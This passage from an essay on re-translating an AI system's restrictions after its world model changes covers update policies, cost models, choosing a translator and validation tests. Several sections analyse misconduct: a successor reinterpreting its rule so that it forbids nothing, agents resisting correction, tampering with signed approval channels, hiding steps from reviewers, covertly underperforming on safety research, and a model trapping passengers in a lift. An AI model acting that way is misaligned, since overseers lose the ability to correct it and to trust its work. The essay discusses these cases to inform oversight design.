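An experiment on splits would need a concept with two descriptions that always coincide in the labelled data, like the top and bottom digits in Armstrong's images. The experimenters would fit a probe, train the model further on material that includes cases fitting only one description, and then compare how the frozen, realigned and refitted probes classify such cases. If the three probes classified them differently, the choice of repair would have determined what the rule means, and all three might still have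 an excellent AUC on the old labels.

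## Deciding when to re-translate

A developer who can tell which revisions break a translation must still decide when to check for them and when to re-translate. The developer can choose from at least seven policies. Suppose that at the handoff, the successor's translation forbids the last of five squares.

| Policy | In the corridor |
|---|---|
| Translate once and accept drift | The rule goes on forbidding square 5, whatever the robot learns |
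| Translate once and hold the ontology fixed | The robot may never model anything but five squares |
| Define the restriction on sensor readings | The robot must never receive the reading "right end" |
| Translate in advance to a family of ontologies | Rules for every corridor of 2 to 100 squares are ready at the handoff |
| Re-translate at intervals | A developer recomputes φ on the first of each month |
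| Re-translate when a signal fires | A developer recomputes φ when the robot's predictions start to fail |
| Gate every revision | The robot plans with five squares until a translation for six has passed |

Accepting drift requires no work after the handoff. It is reasonable if the system will soon retire, if a broken rule would do little harm, or if the only planned updates are ones that rarely disturb fixed detectors, such as quantization. It also suits a system that discards what it learns, as AdaJEPA does after each episode, because a stale translation then lasts only until the episode ends.

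For other systems, nobody knows beforehand whether the drifted rule will be too strict or too lax. A small drift can also be harder to deal with than a complete break, because people notice when a robot suddenly refuses to move but may not notice when it stops a square too late.

### Holding the ontology fixed

A designer could rule out the kind of learning that makes translations stale. The successor would revise its probabilities but keep the ontology in which the restriction is stated, so the restriction would always return a value. De Blanc objects that an agent with a fixed ontology is not very powerful. AIXI-atomic, an imaginary agent from the Arbital article on ontology identification, shows a more serious problem.

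AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, considers every program that could be producing its observations and chooses the actions it expects to bring the most reward. A program that predicts a webcam's output perfectly may still have no recognisable part that stands for diamonds, so nobody can write a goal about diamonds that applies to all such programs. AIXI-atomic avoids this by considering only simulated universes made of classical atoms, as physicists pictured them around 1900. Each universe contains one computer, which runs the agent, and a known function turns the simulated light reaching the webcam into data. In any of these universes, the agent can count the carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, so its goal never needs translating.

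AIXI-atomic would explain quantum experiments by supposing that a giant computer made of atoms was simulating them. According to Arbital, an agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that thinks such universes are possible but values everything in them equally. A restriction would fail in the same way as the goal. If the rule were "never break a diamond", AIXI-atomic would apply it to diamonds in the universe outside the supposed simulation, leaving the diamonds on the table in front of it unprotected.

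Such an agent never faces an ontological crisis. Its prior (the probabilities it starts with) and its goal use the same ontology, which it never abandons, so there is nothing to translate. By the definitions used here, its restriction never goes stale either. But the designers wanted to protect real diamonds, which an ontology without nuclei couldn't represent. Keeping the ontology fixed has turned a possible later failure into an error that was there from the start and shows up only when someone does the right experiment.

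A commenter on the Arbital article argues that the whole difficulty comes from the choice of example. Making diamonds is such a simple goal that it tempts people to write down a model of the world and point to the diamonds in it, a strategy the commenter thinks everyone already regards as a dead end. That judgement seems fair for an agent that might discover new physics, but engineers do use fixed ontologies in narrower systems, with some success.

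*Grounding Generative Planners in Verifiable Logic* (Wu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes VIRF, a planner for household robots. A language model drafts a plan, and a logic program checks each step against an ontology of household hazards, such as metal in a running microwave. To extend the ontology, a language model drafted rules from safety documents and cited the sentences it relied on. A human expert then accepted, corrected or rejected each rule. This process produced 92 rules in two days. In tests on simulated household tasks, none of VIRF's plans contained a hazardous action, compared with 9.8% and 11.9% for two planners that had neither the rules nor the checker. With a weaker language model as planner, the same rules cut the rate from 11.0% to 1.3%, so developers can replace the planner without rewriting the rules.

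VIRF also handles missing values well. If the checker lacks a fact it needs, such as what liquid a bottle contains, it returns "unknown" and asks the user. A robot built this way wouldn't treat the missing value for square 6 as permission.

However, the fixed ontology has to cover the right hazards. With only the rules drawn from documents, 11.0% of plans were hazardous, compared with 1.0% with only the hand-written rules. Wu and colleagues list the static ontology as a limitation and suggest that future versions learn new rules and verify them before adding them.

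Fixing the ontology also doesn't remove the need for a translation map. Image models have to turn camera pictures into the ontology's terms, such as "hot" or "made of metal", as φ does in the corridor. This step was 76.3% accurate on 30 test scenes, and the main results instead used scene descriptions that people had checked. When a developer updates the image models, the map can become inaccurate even if no rule changes.

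### Sensor readings and translations made in advance

A rule about sensor readings never needs re-translating, but the robot can satisfy it by covering the sensor. Such a rule can also settle a split without anyone noticing the choice. For example, "never receive the reading *right end*" allows the robot into the alcove beyond square 5. The rule is still useful as a second alarm beside the translated rule, because it takes few resources and doesn't depend on the world model.

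Translating in advance avoids both weaknesses if the designer chose the family well. De Blanc imagines an agent spreading its probability over all the ontologies in the family, so discovering a sixth square would only shift probability from one model to another. The corridor needs 99 translations, most of which nobody will use, but software can make them before anyone switches the robot on. For discoveries outside the family, such as a side passage, the safest rule is probably to keep the robot out of anything new until a translation covers it.

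### How often to re-translate

If a developer does re-translate, a simple cost model gives a rough idea of how often to do it. The numbers here are invented. Suppose revisions that break the translation arrive at random, at an average rate of λ = 0.1 a month. While the translation is stale, harm and wrongly blocked useful work together cost h = 200 a month. The developer re-translates every T months, at a cost of c = 10 each time.

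When λT is small, the chance of a break during one interval is about λT. On average the break comes halfway through, which leaves the translation stale for T/2. The expected stale time per interval is therefore about λT²/2, and the average cost per month is

c/T + hλT/2.

The first term falls as T grows and the second rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

T = √(2c/(hλ)).

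With these numbers, T is √(20/20), or one month. (Without the approximation, the best interval is 1.03 months.) The table compares four schedules over a year, using the exact expected stale time per interval, T − (1 − e^(−λT))/λ.

| Re-translation | Number a year | Cost of re-translating | Expected months stale | Cost of staleness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 1,002 | 1,002 |
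| Every three months | 4 | 40 | 1.6 | 327 | 367 |
| Every month | 12 | 120 | 0.58 | 116 | 236 |
| Every week | 52 | 520 | 0.14 | 27 | 547 |

A single translation has about a 70% chance (1 − e^(−1.2)) of going stale within the year. In this example, even four re-translations a year prevent most of the loss from staleness.

Because of the square root, bad estimates change the answer fairly little. If staleness does four times as much harm as the developer thinks, the best interval is half a month, but keeping to one month puts the combined loss from staleness and re-translation only 25% above its minimum. This helps because nobody has good estimates of λ or h for a real restriction.

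The model's assumptions matter more than its numbers. It assumes that breaks arrive evenly, which is probably wrong. The probe measurements on OLMo 3 suggest that concepts move most at the start of a new stage of training, so a developer might do better to schedule re-translation by training stage than by month. The model also assumes that harm builds up at a steady monthly rate, which is a poor fit when a rule forbids something irreversible. If h is 2 million, the formula gives an interval of about seven hours, which may be less time than a careful re-translation takes. In that case a schedule makes no sense, and the system has to wait for the translation.

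### Starting again from the source record

The cost model assumes that every re-translation succeeds. Suppose instead that 2% of them introduce an error. If each re-translation builds on the last and nobody corrects the errors, the probability that the twelfth contains an error is 1 − 0.98¹², or about 22%. If each starts from the source record, that probability is only 2%. Over a year of monthly re-translations, the expected time with a faulty rule is about 1.5 months in the first case and a quarter of a month in the second. Re-translating more often makes the first case worse, because each re-translation can add a lasting error.

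A chain of re-translations can go wrong even if every link is correct. Armstrong's red-cube example can be adapted to the furnace rule. In the room where the designers trained the parent, every red object is a cube and every cube is red. The parent's model records only colour, and its rule is "no red objects in the furnace". The successor first moves to a wider world, where some cubes are blue and some red things are round, but it still records only colour, so the rule carries over in just one natural way. Then the successor starts recording shape too. By now the rule concerns colour in a world where colour and shape vary separately, so "no red objects" is again the only natural continuation.

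Neither step looks like a split, but comparing the final model directly with the training room shows that "no red objects" and "no cubes" fit the designers' examples equally well. If the designers were worried about sharp corners damaging the furnace, the two steps have lost their rule even though no one made a mistake. In Armstrong's terms, natural refactoring isn't transitive, so two natural steps in a row may not add up to a natural step.

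Working from the latest translation can save time, since the parent's model may by now be so different from the successor's that finding a map between them is slow. A developer can use the latest translation as a first guess and still judge the result against the source record. If someone has already ruled on a split, that ruling should go into the record too, or someone will have to decide the question again at every re-translation.

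### Waiting for a signal

A perfect signal would make schedules unnecessary. In the invented example, breaks occur 1.2 times a year on average, so re-translating only when needed would cost 12 a year. Real signals miss some breaks and raise false alarms. Suppose one catches 90% of breaks immediately and gives six false alarms a year. The breaks it misses average 0.01 a month, and the best schedule for those is one re-translation every 3.2 months. The schedule and the alarms together cost about 147 a year, compared with 236 for the monthly schedule alone, so the signal is worth having, but scheduled re-translations are still needed, only less often.

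Deciding what to measure is harder. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) compares several signals on robots with learned world models. In its method, a classifier trained on recordings labelled safe or unsafe marks part of the model's state space as failure, and this region then stays fixed. A second learned function, V, estimates how far the robot can stay from failure if it acts as safely as possible from a given state onwards. When V for the predicted next state falls to a threshold, a safety controller takes over.

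V is only as accurate as the world model used to train it, so Cao and Bansal correct V during operation. At each step they measure the distance between the predicted state and the state the encoder infers from the next observation. Recent errors set a radius around the next prediction, and the filter uses the lowest value of V it finds within that radius. In their tests, they aim for one error in five to fall outside the radius. Each error that does lowers the permitted share by 4 percentage points, which tends to widen the radius, and each error inside the radius raises the share by 1 point. The filter becomes more cautious when the model has been predicting badly, up to a limit set from earlier trial runs.

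In one test, a simulated car drove into a slippery zone that made it move 1.5 times as fast as its world model predicted. One rival method measures disagreement among several predictors, but they all made much the same wrong prediction, so it raised no alarm before the car crashed. Another compares the safety estimate with the target used to train it, but both came from the same mistaken model, so the score stayed at zero for several steps. The new method uses prediction error, which rose sharply as soon as the car entered the zone, and the corrected filter steered the car clear. In a test with a real robot arm that tossed a tomato into a bin, with delayed camera images, the best rival rescued half as many failing runs as the new method.

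Cao and Bansal say that their method gives no formal guarantee of safety. They do prove a limit on how often prediction errors exceed the radius. With the settings from their simulated arm, in at least 95% of runs of 1,000 steps, no more than about 32% of the errors exceed it. This limit holds only if new runs resemble the ones used for calibration.

The main limitation for translated restrictions is that the method corrects only the estimate of whether the robot will reach the failure region, not the region itself. Prediction error is a good sign that a model's predictions are wrong, but a translation can be stale even when the predictions are perfect. For example, a successor that has renumbered its squares from the right still predicts every reading correctly, but its rule now forbids the wrong end. The alarm can also go off when the translation is still good. The slippery zone would trigger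 it even though the world model hadn't changed and the boundary of the failure region might still be right.

A change to the system itself is a more direct signal. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that take part in their own improvement, gives the example of action normalization. A robot's learned controller often outputs movements on a standard scale, which software converts into physical units using statistics from the training data. Updating those statistics shifts the scale, so any limit stated on the old scale needs rechecking. If one unit stood for 3 centimetres before the update and 4 afterwards, a limit of two units would grow from 6 centimetres to 8 without anyone editing it. The robot might predict its own movements just as well as before, but a record of the update would show at once that the limit needed rechecking.

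### Gating every revision

Under the strictest policy, no revision can guide action until its re-translation has passed. The new model can still make predictions in the background while the old model and its working translation stay in control. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) makes a similar recommendation for robots in general, saying that release after an update should require evidence about the complete combination of components under the intended conditions. It also describes the Seldonian framework for designing learning algorithms that can return no solution when the evidence is too thin. Applied to a restriction, this means the old version stays in control if the re-translation fails or remains undecided.

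In the invented example, a gate costs 10 per revision, whether or not the revision would have broken anything. The monthly schedule costs about 20 a month, so, ignoring the cost of delay, the gate is cheaper when there are fewer than two revisions a month. At Cursor's fastest pace, one release every five hours, the gate would cost 1,440 a month. If staleness were a hundred times as costly, the best schedule would cost 200 a month, and the gate would be cheaper for fewer than 20 revisions a month. Gating therefore suits systems that have occasional releases and restrictions that are costly to leave stale.

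Delaying an update has drawbacks too. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) notes that strict gates hold up useful updates, and suggests stricter release rules for agents with high-impact tools than for assistants that can only read. Delay can also be dangerous. If the revised model accounts for wheel slip and the old one doesn't, the robot is more likely to slide into the forbidden square while it still uses the old model. A model like AdaJEPA's changes after each stretch of movement, which leaves no time for anyone to approve each change, so anyone gating such a system would have to approve the range of possible adjustments beforehand.

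The check for whether to re-translate also has to cover more than changes to weights. In *Physical AI*, a survey of robotics, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) say that new weights need validation before release. They treat memory as a separate path, through which a robot can keep new records or skills without any change to its weights. A check on weights alone would miss these additions. For software agents, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* counts changes to prompts, tool descriptions, memory policies and document collections as learning, and recommends that developers keep versions of them.

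In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain why approving the parts one by one isn't enough. A single update can change how the model represents states, how it ranks plans, where its alarm thresholds should lie and whether its backup controller still works with the other parts. They recommend freezing the list of components before testing a release and setting the pass marks before anyone sees the results. A rollback should count as successful only if it restores the whole previous combination, passes a short test and meets a deadline.

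These are proposals. Researchers have mostly tested one release at a time, and the survey calls testing across versions the largest gap in the evidence about operating such systems. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* also treats testing over several generations as an open problem, and notes that a hardware change, such as a new gripper, can break behaviour in ways that rolling back the software won't fix. Nobody has yet tried gating a restriction through a long series of revisions, so the case for doing so rests on argument.

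### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses the *predetermined change control plan* as a middle course between reviewing every update to a medical device and trusting the manufacturer. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without a new submission for each. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, point out that some modifications still require a new submission. The August 2025 version of the guidance is final, but it consists of recommendations.

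The European Union's AI Act contains a similar exception. Under Article 43(4), on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment (a check that it meets the Act's requirements) after any substantial modification. Systems that keep learning in use are exempt for changes that the provider determined in advance and that were part of the first assessment. The Commission's *Recital 128* page explains that a new operating system or software architecture may affect compliance, so the modified system should count as new, but automatic adaptation need not have this effect if it meets those two conditions.

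This exception has little practical effect yet, because the EU has postponed the requirements that a conformity assessment checks high-risk systems against. The Digital Omnibus on AI, published in the Official Journal of the European Union as *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* on 24 July 2026, amended the Act and took effect three days later. Under the amended *Article 113*, the requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. For medical devices that keep learning, the law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*, finds it unclear how the exception fits with the separate rules on devices.

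Both schemes resemble de Blanc's family of ontologies, since someone lists the possible changes before the system is in use. The FDA's version usefully adds the method for validating each change. A plan for a restriction could also approve a procedure in advance, instead of requiring someone to translate the rule for every corridor beforehand. When the successor adopts new coordinates or adds harmless detail, software would recompute φ from the source record, reset the threshold and run an agreed set of tests. The revision would take effect if it passed. Approving the procedure once would remove most of the burden of gating frequent updates, provided that most of them are routine.

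A plan of this kind can't settle a split that its author didn't foresee. It can only specify what happens when one appears, such as keeping the robot off both square 5 and the alcove until someone with the authority to decide has chosen between them. The plan therefore depends heavily on how reliably the software detects splits, because a split misclassified as harmless detail would go through under an approval that nobody meant to give it.

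## Deciding who re-translates

A change control plan has to name a *translator*, the person or system that carries out each re-translation. The main candidates are the successor itself, a preserved copy of the parent, the people who set the restriction, and a separate AI system. An ideal translator would understand the successor's new model, know what the restriction used to forbid, have no stake in the answer, and keep pace with the revisions, but each candidate falls short on at least one of these criteria.

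| Translator | Knowledge of the new model | Grasp of the old meaning | Stake in the answer | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successor | The best available | Whatever it retained or can read in the source record | High if the restriction blocks its goals | Immediate |
| Preserved parent | None beyond its own concepts | Exact, for states it can represent | Low if it has no other task | Fast |
| People who set the restriction | Slight | Good on the purpose, patchy on details | Mixed, since they want both safety and useful work | Hours to weeks |
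| Separate AI system | Good if the developer gives it access | Only what the source record holds | Depends on its training | Fast |

### Would the successor keep its own restriction?

The successor can re-translate the restrictions as soon as its model changes, but whether a developer can trust the result depends on the successor's goals. One reason for trust comes from Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that an agent with a goal will want its future self to have the same goal, because a future self with other aims would do less to achieve it.

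*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) turns this argument into a theorem and shows where it fails. At every step, the paper's agent chooses an action and the utility function its next version will use. A utility function scores each history of actions and sensor readings from 0 to 1, and the agent values a plan by the expected sum of these scores, with later ones counting for less.

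In one of their examples, an agent plays chess through a text interface and finds a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. A *hedonistic* agent scores the future with whatever function it will have by then, so it makes the change. An *ignorant* agent scores the future with its current function but overlooks how the change would affect its later moves, so it is indifferent and may make the change by accident. A *realistic* agent also uses its current function, but it predicts that its altered self would stop trying to win, so it leaves the function alone.

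The theorem covers realistic agents. The proof starts with such an agent considering a handover to a version that would, after some possible observation, act worse by the agent's present standards. The agent gives every possible observation a nonzero probability, so the handover would lower the expected score, and an agent that chooses optimally will reject it. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent may still make harmless changes, such as making its code faster.

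Whether this protects a restriction depends on where the designers put it. Suppose the corridor robot can collect ten parcels a day, three of them from square 5, and its utility function gives it a point for each. If the function also subtracts 1,000 points for standing at the right end, the theorem helps protect the restriction. A version that ignored the penalty would score badly on the present function, so a realistic successor keeps the penalty. Rescaling the points to fit between 0 and 1 doesn't change this result.

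Now let the function count only parcels, while separate software blocks any plan for which c∘φ returns 1. Once the successor has found the alcove, "the right end" can mean either square 5, which leaves the robot seven parcels a day, or the alcove, which leaves it all ten. A successor that judges futures by its present goal will prefer the second reading, whatever the designers meant. It would also keep all ten parcels with a φ that matches every square with the parent's first square, since c∘φ would then forbid nothing. An agent that preserves its goal therefore has no reason to preserve a restriction that lowers the parcel count. A φ that forbids nothing is easy to catch, but there are reasonable arguments for reading "the right end" as the alcove, so a self-serving translation is hardest to recognise when a term splits into two meanings like this.

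Another design would subtract points for whatever is forbidden by the translation in force at the time, even if the successor wrote that translation itself. This makes the successor hedonistic about its restriction, so it does best by writing a translation that forbids nothing. The designers can avoid that by having it judge each proposed translation by the one already in force. But the translation in force has no value for the alcove, so it can't determine how a new translation should treat it.

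Even a restriction inside the utility function is only partly protected. Everitt and colleagues use a model in which utility depends on actions and sensor readings, whose form never changes, so the function never has to move to a new ontology. They also point out that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct a badly specified function. If learning changes the function, the agent will want to turn itself into one that doesn't learn. A successor that valued its restriction exactly as first translated would likewise resist re-translation by anyone, even after the translation was out of date.

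It may be better to give the successor a fixed aim of respecting what the designers meant, but leave it uncertain about what that was. If it thinks the two readings are equally likely and the penalty is 1,000 points, it will keep off square 5 and collect seven parcels a day. Asking the designers would raise the expected average to 8.5, because there is an even chance that their answer would open square 5. Asking is therefore worth up to 1.5 parcels a day to the successor, which gives it a reason to learn the true answer. But its aim now depends on the concepts of "the designers" and "what they meant", which must also keep their meaning as it learns.

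### A preserved copy of the parent

A copy of the parent that never learns will apply c the same way for as long as it runs. It also preserves how the parent interprets c, which a written rule leaves out. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026) examines lists of principles that software infers from preferences between answers. Two models can read the same principle and disagree about whether it applies or which answer it favours, so its meaning depends partly on the model that applies it. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes work on such lists in which different models applying the same list agreed only 73% of the time. If a restriction works the same way, part of its meaning depends on the parent, and a source record that kept only the text would lose that part.

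However, the copy can't represent anything that the successor has learned since the handoff. For example, the copy might model five squares with a wall at the end, and allow for an occasional misread sensor but not for moves that go wrong. It is then played a recording of the robot moving, under supervision, from square 5 into the alcove and back. When the robot enters the alcove, its sensor reads "neither", but the copy keeps it on square 5 and treats the reading as a fault. When the robot moves left, back onto square 5, the end sensor fires, but the copy now places it on square 4 and treats that reading as a second fault. The copy therefore permits the robot to be on square 5, which the parent's rule closed.

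A developer could train the copy on the new corridor, but it would then be another successor, and its concept of "right end" might have shifted too. It seems safer to use the copy only on recordings that its model predicts well. If the sensor misreads once in a hundred times, two faults in a row have a probability of one in 10,000, and software could discard the copy's verdict whenever its model gives a recording a probability that low. As the successor's world grows, the software will discard more verdicts, and the share it discards shows the developer how far the copy has fallen behind.

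### People, and the concept of a programmer

The people who set the restriction are the best source on its purpose, though they will understand little of a model whose states are lists of 384 numbers. The successor could ask them whenever it is unsure, but Arbital points out that the instruction to ask the programmers can itself need re-translating, because the successor has to find the programmers in its own world model. If its instructions described them as made of carbon atoms and its new physics contains only quantum fields, it may not know whom to ask. Arbital has no candidate formula for how an agent should redefine such terms after its model changes.

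The same thing can happen without new physics. Suppose the successor learned that its operator is the person who types commands at a console. A year later, scheduling software sends most commands through the operator's account, while the operator supervises from another building. "Whoever uses the console" and "whoever is responsible for the robot" used to refer to the same person, but now a program answers questions sent to the console.

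One reply is to fix the communication channel instead of the concept of a programmer. The successor would accept a ruling only if it carried a particular cryptographic signature, so it would not need to know what a programmer is. But this is a rule about sensor readings, so the successor could satisfy it by tampering, for example by stealing the key or pressuring whoever holds it. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge a similar gap in their theorem, which shows that a realistic agent won't change its utility function but doesn't show that it won't tamper with the readings the function receives. The key might also be passed on in good faith to someone with no authority over the restriction.

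Asking before a revision takes effect is more promising. The system's old concept of the operator still works at that point, so the system can put the question to the right person. The operator can also confirm that the new model identifies the same person. The concept then has to stay accurate through only one revision at a time. This doesn't help with revisions that nobody notices, and a series of small, acceptable changes can still result in the system identifying the wrong person.

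The developer can also avoid relying on the successor to decide who re-translates. If a new translation takes effect only when the developer's release process installs it, company rules determine who may approve it, and the successor needn't identify that person. This stops the regress on the question of who approves translations. But the successor must still not deceive or coerce the approvers, which is another restriction stated in terms of people. The arrangement also gets weaker as AI systems take over more of the release process.

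### AI systems as translators and judges

A separate AI system could work through each revision as it arrives. Research from 2026 suggests it would do some parts of the job well and others badly.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to train small models to show less of a fault such as deception or sycophancy. Three to five public tests provided the score for each fault, and a method didn't count if it made the model significantly less capable. The agents improved the scores for all ten faults, and their leading methods also worked on a test they had never seen. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers couldn't revise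 their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher.

Recomputing φ after a change of coordinates is a similar job. The labelled cases in the source record provide the score, and the developer can hide some of them from the translator. When Chen and colleagues had agents work against only one test, the methods didn't generalise. A translator should therefore have labelled cases from several sources, such as the end sensor, the camera and supervised trial runs.

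The evidence is much weaker for choosing between two readings of a rule, which calls for judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, gave the researchers' answer for 60% of 92 pairs. Guessing would score 50%, and another researcher would score an estimated 77%. Each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, and almost all the scores were statistically hard to distinguish from chance. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

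Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the proposals answered different questions. If those 74 are among the 92 pairs, it got only about four of the other 18 right. Both proposals in each of those 18 pairs answer the same question, so they are the closest match to choosing between two readings of one rule, though 18 pairs are too few to prove much. More effort might also raise the scores. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimates that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and says Fable 5 seems to have written very little reasoning and done no web search.

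*rTaste* (2026) found a similar gap between proposing and judging. Research agents read a recent paper and proposed five inexpensive follow-up experiments. For the four larger models, about three in five proposals met the study's standard, but the agents were worse at judging their proposals than at making them. Teams of agents running on the same model did not, on average, propose measurably better experiments than a single agent. A developer who wants AI help with a split should therefore have the AI list possible readings but not rely on it to choose among them. Using more copies of the same model probably won't lengthen the list much.

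An AI translator may also have a stake in the outcome. Chen and colleagues excluded 2.4% of 1,601 runs for cheating, which included hiding a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses evidence that an OpenAI model secretly did worse work on safety research. A translator that runs on the same underlying model as the successor may share its motives and blind spots, so a different developer's model would be a better choice.

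### How differently models read the same rule

The choice of AI translator can change the result even when no candidate has a stake in it. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) adapted 56 rules from the constitution that Anthropic uses to train Claude, and had five open models judge whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model dissented in more than half of the conversations. For two of those, including "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", at least one dissented in over 85%.

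This measure is strict, because one dissenter among the five models breaks unanimity. If each model independently departed from a common view in 13% of conversations, all five would agree in only about half. Even so, a 13% chance that a translator reads the rule differently is high for a restriction that someone's safety depends on.

He et al. also told the models to read the rules either narrowly (by the text) or broadly (by the purpose), and looked at conversations where the choice of reading reversed the verdict. Without either instruction, all five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, although most leaned narrow on a few rules. That is mildly reassuring for anyone who fears narrow readings, but these models had nothing to gain from either verdict.

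A broad reading of a restriction can be less safe than a narrow one. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it operated a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot from letting humans come to harm through inaction. Earlier passengers had mentioned a lockdown over a deadly virus, and then a couple who seemed unaware of it asked for the lobby. GPT-4 decided to lock them in the lift for their own safety and released them only after hearing that some time had passed.

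Instructions on how to interpret a rule can reduce the disagreement. He and colleagues wrote twelve, based on the principles courts use to interpret statutes, and tried them on the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The models disagreed most, or nearly most, when they had no instruction, but which instructions helped varied from rule to rule. A source record could therefore include an interpretive instruction that has been tested on that particular restriction.

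He and colleagues also propose rewriting a rule until different interpreters agree about it. This is risky for restrictions, because interpreters can agree about a rule that has lost its old meaning. They would all agree, for example, about a rule that forbids nothing. To guard against this, the formula includes a second term that can penalise large edits, and that term would need a lot of weight for a restriction.

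### Dividing the work over the alcove

Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the tests, AI agents search for methods, and people then refine the results. A similar division of work would work for the alcove, with one more role for the parent's copy.

The successor supplies the evidence: the recording of the cleaning machine, its new six-square model, and a list of the states its present translation doesn't cover. It may argue for a reading in writing, but someone else should write the final list of readings, since the successor could leave out the ones that reduce its parcel count. The parent's copy then labels every recording that its model predicts well. These labels confirm which old verdicts any new reading has to reproduce.

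Next, a separate AI system proposes the readings and looks for situations in which they lead to different verdicts. It could use the method of Dong and colleagues, who give a language model two versions of a policy and ask for realistic cases that comply with one and violate the other. For the two meanings of "right end", the model might describe a robot fetching a parcel from square 5, a robot waiting in the alcove while people use the door, and a technician putting a repaired robot down behind the curtain.

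People then rule on those cases, which is easier than ruling on a map between two models. Baig and colleagues found a way to make such rulings more consistent. Researchers scored proposals individually, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement was 53% before the discussion and 68% for the revised preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Some disagreements arose only because one person had misread a proposal. For the alcove, two or more people would judge each case separately before comparing answers, and anyone who wasn't confident would say so. Software can then compute φ to fit the rulings, and the rulings go into the source record with their reasons.

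Until the ruling arrives, the double ban on square 5 and the alcove stays in force. The successor can keep working in squares 1 to 4 and improving its predictions, but it should enter the disputed squares only under supervision.

The plan also has to specify what happens if nobody answers. If the squares opened after a week without an answer, the successor would gain by asking at a bad time or burying the question among a hundred others. If the squares stay closed, the successor has a reason to make the question clear and easy to answer. The people answering may still let questions pile up, because they lose only a few parcels when a square stays closed. In a setting like the lift, where the cautious-looking option can trap someone, the plan needs a named person on call instead of an indefinite default.

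### When people's own concept has split

This arrangement assumes that somebody can say which squares the rule should cover. But the designers may never have thought about an alcove, or one may have worried about the door while another worried about the curtain catching in the wheels.

Dong and colleagues offer a way to tell these situations apart. Each person answers two questions about a case: does the rule permit it, and does the rule prohibit it? Averaging the answers gives a number x, which is 1 if the person thinks the rule permits the case, 0 if they think the rule prohibits it, and 0.5 if they think it does neither. If the average of x over everyone is m, the disagreement score is 4m(1 − m), which runs from 0 to 1. The score is the sum of two parts:

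- individual uncertainty, which is four times the average of x(1 − x);
- disagreement between people, which is four times the variance of x.

Suppose ten people are asked whether the robot may stand in the alcove. If five are sure that it may and five are sure that it may not, the score is 1, all of it from disagreement between people. If all ten think the rule neither permits nor prohibits it, the score is also 1, but all of it comes from individual uncertainty. According to Dong and colleagues, Chen and Zhang showed in 2023 that more context reduces individual uncertainty, while discussion reduces disagreement between people. If the ten are uncertain, the developer should first show them where people walk when they come through the door. If they are still uncertain once they know all the relevant facts, there is probably no answer yet for any translator to find.

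They then need a decision, which the source record should describe as a new rule with a date and an author, not as the original meaning. Legal systems do this routinely. As He and colleagues describe, government agencies turn vague statutes into specific regulations, and courts follow earlier rulings so that the same question gets the same answer. He and colleagues note that methods for training AI on written principles have no comparable safeguards, such as appeals or a record of what the drafters intended. For the corridor, the decision should probably involve both the people who use the door and the robot's owners, since they bear different risks.

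A vague rule, such as "keep clear of the right-hand area", may not win over a group that can't agree on a precise one. Dong and colleagues studied two large public discussions and found that more ambiguous statements did not attract broader support. The ambiguity seemed to weaken strong agreement without winning over opponents. A vague rule would also leave the next translator with the same split, and the source record would no longer show that the designers had disagreed.

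## Checking a new translation

The developer has to decide whether to install a re-translated restriction, whoever translated it, and four tests can inform that decision. It makes sense to start with the cheap tests, because they catch the crudest errors and show where the expensive ones are worth the money.

### Labelled cases from the source record

The easiest test is to replay the labelled recordings in the source record through the successor's current model and compare the output of c∘φ with each label. This would catch a φ that numbers the squares from the wrong end, because c∘φ would classify every recording made at the right-hand wall as "permitted".

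Developers should count errors on forbidden and permitted cases separately. If only 20 of 2,000 recordings show a forbidden state, a translation that forbids nothing still agrees with 99% of the labels. An error-free result is also weaker evidence when there are fewer forbidden cases. A translation that wrongly permits 1% of forbidden states has about a 5% chance of classifying 300 randomly chosen ones correctly, so 300 forbidden cases without an error make an error rate above 1% unlikely. Twenty without an error only make a rate above 14% unlikely.

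Those figures apply only to situations like the recorded ones. Both meanings of "right end" fit the old recordings, so a translation can pass perfectly and still be wrong about the alcove.

### The round trip

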